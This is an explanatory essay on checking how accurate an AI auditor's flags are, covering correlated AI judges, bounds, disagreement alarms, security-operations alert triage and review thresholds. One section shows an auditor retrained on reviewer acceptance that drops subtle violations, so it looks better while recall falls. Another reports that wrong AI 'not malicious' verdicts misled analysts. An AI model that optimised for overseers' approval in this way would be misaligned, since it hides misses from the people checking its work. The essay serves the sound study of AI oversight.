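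Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence when their verdicts are strongly correlated. The level of agreement can also depend on whether a record contains a violation. Suppose that judges split about evenly on each harmless record but nearly all give the same verdict on each violation, flagging half of the violations and passing the other half. Each judge then flags half of both kinds of record, so its verdicts alone carry no information, and a method that assumes the judges are independent cannot tell the two kinds apart. A method that uses the level of agreement can separate them almost perfectly if there are enough judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this and give a second example in which every judge does better than chance, yet methods that assume independence still misclassify a fixed share of records however many judges vote.

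They also tested the model on six AI judges and three tasks with known labels, which they used only to score the results.

| Task | Accuracy with dependence modelled | Accuracy of a weighted vote assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 90% | 82% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 72% |
| Is a summary correct? | 68% | 61% |

This is good evidence that modelling dependence helps sort records. It is weaker evidence that the model can estimate a judge's precision or recall, which the experiment's results do not include. The theory also assumes the right couplings are known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not yet shown that their fitting procedure finds them.

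With three judges, the most flexible version of the model has 13 unknowns (six numbers for each kind of record, plus prevalence) but only seven independent frequencies. Five judges give 31 of each, and six give 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies. A single solution requires at least as many frequencies as unknowns, but having that many does not guarantee one. The model also leaves out dependence that appears only among three or more judges at once.

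### Two worlds with the same verdicts

No method can recover the truth from verdicts alone if any kind of dependence between the judges' errors is possible. The example of the three judges and the 900 lookalikes shows why. In one case, 2,000 records contain violations, and judges 1 and 2 wrongly flag 900 harmless ones. In another, all 2,900 records contain violations, and judge 3 misses many of them. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any estimate of judge 1's precision that uses only the verdicts must also be the same. The true precision is 47% in the first case and 68% in the second, so the estimate is wrong in at least one.

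More records would not help, because the two worlds would still produce the same frequencies. Requiring every judge to do better than chance would not help either, because they all do so in both worlds. A more capable judge might make fewer mistakes, but no one could confirm this from its verdicts alone.

Chen and colleagues prove the general result by considering judges whose verdicts follow the same pattern on violations as on harmless records. Mixing the two groups in any proportion then reproduces the observed frequencies, so the data can't rule out any prevalence from 0% to 100%. Assuming that judges flag violations at least as often as harmless records doesn't change this, because the two rates could still be equal. A method that always reports an interval must report "0% to 100%" at least 90% of the time if its 95% intervals are to be reliable in all such cases.

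The validator needs information from outside the verdicts to tell the worlds apart. This could be labels for some of the 900 disputed records, a test that reproduces the violation, or a defensible limit on how badly the judges can perform.

### What the "Verification Tax" proves

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar argument to reach a conclusion about calibration error that is easy to overstate. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an auditor gives all its flags 90% confidence and 70% are right, its calibration error is 20 percentage points.

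Wang proves that, without labels, any estimate of calibration error can be wrong by at least 50 points in the worst case, however many AI verdicts it uses. The proof compares a perfectly calibrated model with one that produces the same outputs but whose confidence is wrong by 100 points. An error that large is possible only if the model is 100% confident and always wrong, or 0% confident and always right. For an auditor that always reports 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be at most 90 points, so the same argument gives a worst-case error of 45 points, which is still far too large for the estimate to be useful.

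With labels, calibration error can be estimated, but slowly. For m randomly chosen labelled cases and an error rate of ε, the smallest achievable error is, apart from a logarithmic factor, proportional to

(Lε ÷ m)<sup>1/3</sup>

where L limits how quickly the gap can change from one confidence level to the next. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels. Estimating a simple share, such as precision, takes only four times as many. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Wang puts the smallest difference that can be told from noise at about 2.8 percentage points for calibration and 0.6 for accuracy.

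The formula also qualifies the paper's claim that better models are harder to audit. As ε falls, the error in the estimate falls too. Auditing becomes harder only when the goal is to detect miscalibration as small as the model's error rate, which takes about four times as many labels each time that rate halves.

None of the theorems limits how well precision or recall can be estimated from labelled flags. Precision among checkable flags can still be estimated to within about 7 points from the 150 labels in the earlier example. Without labels, the two-worlds argument applies to precision and recall, but this follows from the simpler proof by Chen and colleagues and does not depend on anything specific to calibration.

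Confidence scores can still be useful despite a worst-case result. In Wang's own tests on MMLU, three models' confidence predicted which answers were right, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.95, which is enough for dividing flags into strata.

### Bounds that allow any dependence

A validator who can set a minimum for a judge's recall and specificity can limit the range of possible answers without assuming anything about shared errors. Suppose a judge reports a share w of the records, its recall is at least a and its specificity is at least b. It reports at least a × prevalence, so prevalence cannot exceed w ÷ a. It also cannot report more than all the violations and a share 1 − b of the harmless records, which sets a lower limit. Together,

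(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ prevalence ≤ w ÷ a

Each judge produces its own range, and the true value must lie in all of these ranges. This holds even if the judges make every mistake together, because each range depends on one judge's error rates and not on how its errors relate to those of the other judges.

Chen and colleagues applied these bounds to the 1,000 chatbot responses, using the recall and specificity measured against the experts' labels as the minimums.

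| Judge | Flagged as toxic | Minimum recall | Minimum specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true share, 65.0%, lies within all three ranges. GPT-4 sets both ends of the combined range, so the two weaker judges do not narrow it. If the validator had kept only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, the range would have widened to 34.8% to 73.1%.

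The minimums in the table are estimates and could be too high. Replacing them with cautious lower limits, set so that all six are correct at once with 95% confidence, gives a range of 46.8% to 74.4%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give exactly 65.0% from GPT-4's figures, but only because it treats the measured error rates as exact and these rates come from the same responses.

The bounds can narrow the worst-case range for the 300 uncheckable flags in the invented example. The AI judge accepted 126 of them, or 42%. In all three possible pairs of error rates in the earlier table, the judge's recall is at least 60% and its specificity at least 72%. With those minimums, between 19% and 70% of the 300 flags are right. If exactly 30% of the checkable flags are right, the auditor's overall precision is between 27% and 40%, compared with 22.5% to 47.5% without the judge.

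A second judge could narrow this further. If it accepted 45% of the flags and its recall was at least 75%, at most 60% of the flags could be right, and the upper limit on overall precision would fall to 37.5%.

The bounds are less helpful across a whole archive. The hypothetical auditor flags 1.2% of records. If its recall is at least 60% and its specificity at least 99%, the archive contains between about 200 and 2,000 violations. If the validator can guarantee only 98.8% specificity, the lower bound is zero.

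### Alarms from disagreement

Disagreement can reveal poor judges without any labels or minimums. Two judges who disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no items, as in the earlier example, cannot both be more than 85% accurate. More generally,

total wrong verdicts = disagreements + 2 × items that both got wrong

If two judges never disagree on 100 items, they could still have made anywhere from 0 to 200 errors between them, because both could be wrong on the same items. Full agreement therefore proves nothing about their accuracy, whereas a disagreement proves that at least one judge is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel bases a system of alarms on this asymmetry.

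*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm for AI judges. The user sets a standard, such as 90% accuracy, and a program searches for an answer key under which every judge would meet it. If no such key exists, the alarm goes off. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the alarm has no false positives but cannot identify which judge is at fault. It also assumes that the questions have correct answers, so an unclear rule could set it off even if the judges are competent.

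The paper's worked example shows that the program needs checking too. Two graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would make both graders more than 50% accurate on each of the three verdicts, but a key with 7 firsts, 13 seconds and 5 ties would. The first grader could have got 5, 10 and 5 of these right, and the second 4, 13 and 3, so the alarm should not have gone off at that standard. Both graders did fall short of the 50% standard when compared with the human majority, but their verdicts alone did not prove it.

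*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) compares its alarm to a smoke detector and acknowledges that the alarm will not go off when judges behave alike.

The same logic can test the minimums behind the bounds. Suppose a validator assumes that one judge's recall is at least 60% and another's specificity is at least 90%. If the first judge accepts 42% of the flags, at most 70% of the flags are right. If the second accepts 80% of the same flags, at least 78% are right. These bounds contradict each other, so at least one of the assumed minimums is wrong. If the ranges overlap, the minimums could still be wrong.

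### Whether to model dependence or report only bounds

One reason to use a model is that people have to act on the results. Bounds of 27% to 40% may not settle whether an auditor is worth its reviewers' time, and they don't help reviewers choose which of 1,200 flags to read first. Assuming that judges err independently is also a model, and the evidence on AI judges contradicts it. Allowing for dependence made the verdicts on records more accurate in all three of Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests, and made the intervals for repeated judgments reflect the uncertainty much more accurately.

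The objection to dependence models is that they replace one assumption about unseen errors with another. The beta-binomial model assumes a shape for the variation between items, and the Ising model assumes that judges depend on one another only in pairs. The data can contradict these assumptions but not confirm them. The three-judge example fits its data perfectly yet overstates judge 1's precision by 21 points. Chen and colleagues therefore advise basing the main result on measured error rates and using assumptions such as independence only for sensitivity analysis.

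Bounds also depend on assumptions, because minimums measured on labelled cases may not hold for flags that humans cannot check. But readers can see and dispute these assumptions more easily. An expert can say whether it is plausible that a judge rejects at least 72% of wrong flags, while few people could say whether a coupling of 0.4 between two judges is reasonable.

A dependence model is better for deciding which flags to read first, where a mistake in the model wastes some reading time. A published claim about precision should give the bounds first, then the model's estimate as one possibility within them.

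A few labels can do more than either. In the study of repeated judgments, labelling 10% of the items reduced the typical error in estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to 3 for judges that did better than chance, and from 27 to 4 for the others. The researchers chose the labelled items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers, so a purely random sample would have helped somewhat less. Labels can also expose shared errors directly. In the toxicity data, all three models flagged the same 15 harmless responses. The expected number would be one if their errors were independent, so the labels are enough to rule out independence.

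When no labels are available, the validator can use the bounds in reverse to calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be to change the decision. If the organisation needs an overall precision of 25%, at least 10% of the 300 uncheckable flags must be right. The judge accepted 42% of them, so the auditor is sure to meet that standard if the judge rejects at least about 65% of the wrong flags.

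## Alert volume, analysts' verdicts and the choice of threshold

Even when an organisation knows roughly how accurate its auditor is, its staff must still decide what to do about each flag, and their decisions often become the labels for judging or retraining the auditor. Security teams have long experience of both problems. In a security operations centre (SOC), a team watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Detection rules scan the logs and raise alerts. In a first sorting called triage, an analyst either closes each alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. A closed alert may get no further attention.

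Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to alerts after seeing too many, most of them false. Analysts often say the volume of alerts stresses them, but that does not show that they detect fewer attacks.

### What the alerts are about

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115.6 million network alerts from the security operations centre (SOC) of an American supercomputing centre. From December 2020 to July 2022, an automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left almost 13,800 a day. Spending one minute on each would take about 229 hours a day, and the SOC had nine members.

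| Cause of the alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but concerns harmless activity. About 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside firms testing the centre's defences. Many benign triggers are intended exceptions, but the SOC had not always documented the exceptions. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system.

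Precision depends on what counts as a correct alert. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, 27% if failed attempts count too, and 76% if every alert that correctly matched its rule counts. The unknown alerts could raise each figure by up to 24 percentage points.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these false positives to benign triggers. One interviewee described a customer that sold "drop tables", apparently fold-down side tables. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data, and the SOC could not simply switch the rule off.

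A large number of alerts can still miss attacks. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks from the years covered by the alerts. The network alerts had detected seven, so recall was at most 64%. Users, administrators or other tools found the other four.

### Whether false alarms make people miss more

Much of the evidence on alert fatigue describes how analysts feel. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of the 20 practitioners agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. The review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a decline in decision quality as a fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift, but the evidence it cites for this decline consists of analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports.

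Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, measured performance directly. They recruited volunteers through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and IT security office, and analysed results from 51. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alerts, each about a user who had logged in from two distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other.

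| | 50% false alerts | 86% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were right (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision comes from the higher share of false alerts in the second set. Someone who escalated 83% of real alerts and 21% of false ones in both sets would have a precision of 80% on the first and 39% on the second, without becoming any worse at the task. The extra time is a clearer drawback. The two groups reported similar workload and frustration, so self-reports would not have revealed that one group was slower.

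People in the first group escalated 78% of real alerts on average, and people in the second group escalated 69%. This difference was not statistically significant, but people in the second group saw only seven real alerts each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline in detection.

Detection may suffer more when real attacks are very rare. Layman and Roden describe an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which making malicious emails rarer made people worse at spotting them, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In another experiment, people who had trained on alerts of which 52% were real caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms on the same final test than people who had trained on alerts of which 12% were real.

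In the invented example, a third of the flags are right, so the rarity of violations is unlikely to cause problems for the people who review them. It is a bigger concern when reviewers search a sample of the unflagged records, where only about one in a thousand contains a violation. The validator can plant known violations in that sample to measure how many the reviewers miss, which also makes violations less rare.

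### What people do when they see the AI's verdict

Many SOC analysts now see an AI system's verdict before giving their own. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own agent for sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, including one that saw the agent's verdicts and reasons and a control group that worked without the agent. The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono gave some of them false verdicts to see how analysts would react.

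| Email and AI verdict | Errors by analysts who saw the verdict | Errors by the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI flagged it | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, AI wrongly cleared it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI cleared it | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI wrongly flagged it | 54% | 48% |

Analysts relied on the agent mainly when it cleared an email. A wrong "not malicious" verdict raised the share of attacks they missed from 17% to 46%, while the effect of a wrong "malicious" verdict was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts add little by rereading emails the agent has cleared and should spend their time on the others. Bono estimates that limiting the queue to emails the agent flagged let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

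That may be sensible in a SOC, but it is a poor way to measure recall. The invented auditor missed 100 violations. If reviewers read every unflagged record, knowing that the auditor had passed it, and overlooked 46 of the 100, recall would appear to be 88% instead of 80%. If they overlooked 17, it would appear to be 83%. This is another reason to keep the review blind.

Other experiments also find that AI verdicts can mislead experts, though in some studies this was uncommon. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. They switched to the system's conflicting estimate in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions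 were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A review form should therefore make rejecting a flag as easy as accepting it.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by leaving things out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Reviewers who read only the auditor's summary of a record may miss the fact that would show whether the flag is correct.

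### Noticing an error without changing a rating

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and their analysis used 26 of these errors.

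The experts disagreed with the planted errors in 44% of cases and with correct AI scores in 10%. A randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the experts revised their own scores almost as often after seeing a correct AI score (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%).

Experts were usually right to keep their own score in response to a planted error, so the low revision rate does not mean they were careless. Because the rate was low, though, revisions provide very little evidence about whether the AI was right. A validator should ask reviewers directly whether they agree with a flag instead of inferring agreement from changes to their earlier decisions.

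Even asking reviewers directly can give a misleading answer. Suppose people reviewing the invented auditor's flags objected to 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and the validator counted every other flag as accepted. The validator would then count 360 right flags and 448 wrong ones as accepted. That is 67% of all flags, so measured precision would be twice the true figure.

The AI judge also found an error in a video about cell division, in which the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If reviewers like these had all dismissed a flag about the error, their agreement would have been no evidence that the flag was wrong.

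### Why dismissals make poor labels

Closed alerts give a security operations centre (SOC) a large set of ready-made labels, but the labels are ambiguous. An analyst may close an alert because it is a benign trigger, because an attack failed, or because a search found nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that labelling benign triggers and failed attempts simply as "benign" or "malicious" can mislead systems that learn from the data.

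Two security operations centers (SOCs) could label the same alert differently because their analysts have different incentives. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts who serve outside customers may instead forward almost anything suspicious, because they fear fines or looking incompetent.

A correct verdict may rest on a wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. To know whether an auditor found the right fault, a validator therefore needs the reviewer's reason as well as the verdict.

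AI systems that triage alerts can produce biased labels too. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario and let them search the logs for evidence. Five common designs missed 40% to 70% of the 225 attack-related alerts. When the agents' searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.

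Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but about 95% of the alerts it sent were attack-related. The test covered a narrow range of attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests.

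High overall accuracy does not show that a model reliably detects attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 97% of alerts correctly on one dataset, but that dataset contained only five real attacks, and the model missed one of them.

### Retraining on dismissals

An auditor that learns from biased labels can become less useful while appearing to improve. Suppose 155 of the invented auditor's 1,200 flags concern subtle violations, and 55 of those are correct. Reviewers accept only 11 of these 55, but they accept 300 of the 345 other correct flags and reject every wrong flag. If the organisation retrains the auditor to predict which flags reviewers will accept, the auditor may stop flagging subtle violations altogether.

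| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,200 | 1,045 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 345 |
| Share that reviewers accept | 26% | 29% |
| True precision | 33% | 33% |
| Recall | 80% | 69% |

The auditor has learned to raise its acceptance rate, but its precision has not improved and it now misses 55 more violations. The reviewers would be happier with the new version, and their verdicts would not reveal the additional misses.

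Security teams can create the same problem by hand. When a rule raises too many false alarms, someone often adds an exception to stop it firing in that situation. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years, and they lasted about as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique.

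These counts are approximate. When people checked a sample of the changes that the study's program had identified as new exceptions, about 17% were something else. A long-lived exception can also be sound, for instance if it covers a backup program that the organisation still uses. But the rules don't specify when to review an exception, so one that was sound at first can stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

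An organisation can give each exception an expiry date and an owner, and keep dismissals out of the training data unless a reviewer has settled the flag and recorded why. Rechecking a random sample of dismissals will show how many were mistaken. If reviewers accept 70% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones, as in an earlier example, they dismiss 880 of the 1,200 flags, and 120 of those are real violations. A thorough recheck of 100 randomly chosen dismissals would find about 14 real violations.

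### When to act on a flag

Whether to act on a flag depends on the consequences as well as the probability that it is right. Let p be that probability, B the benefit of acting on a true flag, and C the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

(p × B) − ((1 − p) × C)

which is positive when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose logging a false flag for later costs $1, and logging a true one is worth $99 on average because somebody may connect it with other evidence. Suspending an account by mistake costs $900 in lost work, while suspending one with a real violation prevents $2,100 of harm.

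| Response | C | B | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag for later | $1 | $99 | 1% |
| Suspend the account | $900 | $2,100 | 30% |

Even flags that are probably wrong are worth logging. But if nobody reads the log, B is zero and no flag is worth logging.

The probability should describe the particular flag, or at least a group of similar flags. Of the invented auditor's 900 checkable flags, 30% are right, so suspending all 900 accounts would on average gain nothing. But random checks found that 60% of the 300 high-confidence flags were right and only 15% of the 600 low-confidence ones. Acting on the high-confidence flags would therefore gain $270,000, and acting on the low-confidence ones would lose the same amount. The organisation should suspend accounts only for high-confidence flags and log the rest.

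The rule can also help with uncheckable flags. Under the minimum error rates assumed earlier for the AI judge, between 19% and 70% of the 300 uncheckable flags are right. The whole range is above the threshold for logging, so the organisation can log them without knowing the exact figure. The threshold for suspension falls within the range, so the organisation needs either better evidence before suspending an account or a less drastic response, such as asking the account's owner to explain.

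The costs and benefits are often guesses, so it helps to check whether other plausible values would change the decision. If the benefit of a correct suspension could be anywhere from $900 to $8,100, the threshold could range from 50% down to 10%. The high-confidence flags pass at both extremes, but the low-confidence ones pass only if the benefit is more than $5,100.

Analysts apply thresholds of their own, which is another reason to be careful with their verdicts. In Bono's trial, analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one. Calling an email malicious therefore scored better on average whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%, so an analyst could give that verdict while thinking the email was probably harmless. A validator can avoid this ambiguity by asking reviewers how likely a violation is, separately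 from whether they would act on it.

### When review hours are limited

Staff often have to investigate flags, and a threshold rule may lead to more investigations than they have time for. Designers of detection systems seldom plan for this. *After the Breach* (2024) found that only one of the 11 systems it studied took analysts' time into account. The design of the detection rules also affects the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause significantly more work if they do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or if they match very general signs of an attack.

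With limited hours, reviewers should start with the flags that offer the most benefit for each hour of work:

value per hour = (p × B) ÷ hours needed

Analysts then work down the list of flags until their time runs out. The cutoff is higher when they have less time, so some flags that would be worth investigating if considered individually have to wait.

This order can differ from ranking by probability. Suppose staff have 100 hours for the 900 checkable flags, and each high-confidence flag takes 30 minutes to check while each low-confidence flag takes five minutes. If all violations are equally serious, the low-confidence flags come first, because they yield 1.8 violations an hour, compared with 1.2 for the high-confidence flags.

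| Plan for 100 hours | High-confidence flags reviewed | Low-confidence flags reviewed | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable first | 200 | 0 | 120 |
| Most violations per hour first | 100 | 600 | 150 |

If the violations behind high-confidence flags were twice as serious, those flags would come first again.

Either plan always leaves the same kinds of flag unread, such as those that take longest to check. Staff would never learn whether their estimates for those flags were right, so the ranking could stay wrong indefinitely. The organisation should set aside some hours for flags chosen at random, including ones that rank too low for ordinary review. Under the second plan, moving ten hours from high-confidence flags to random checks would lose at most 12 of the 150 violations on average.
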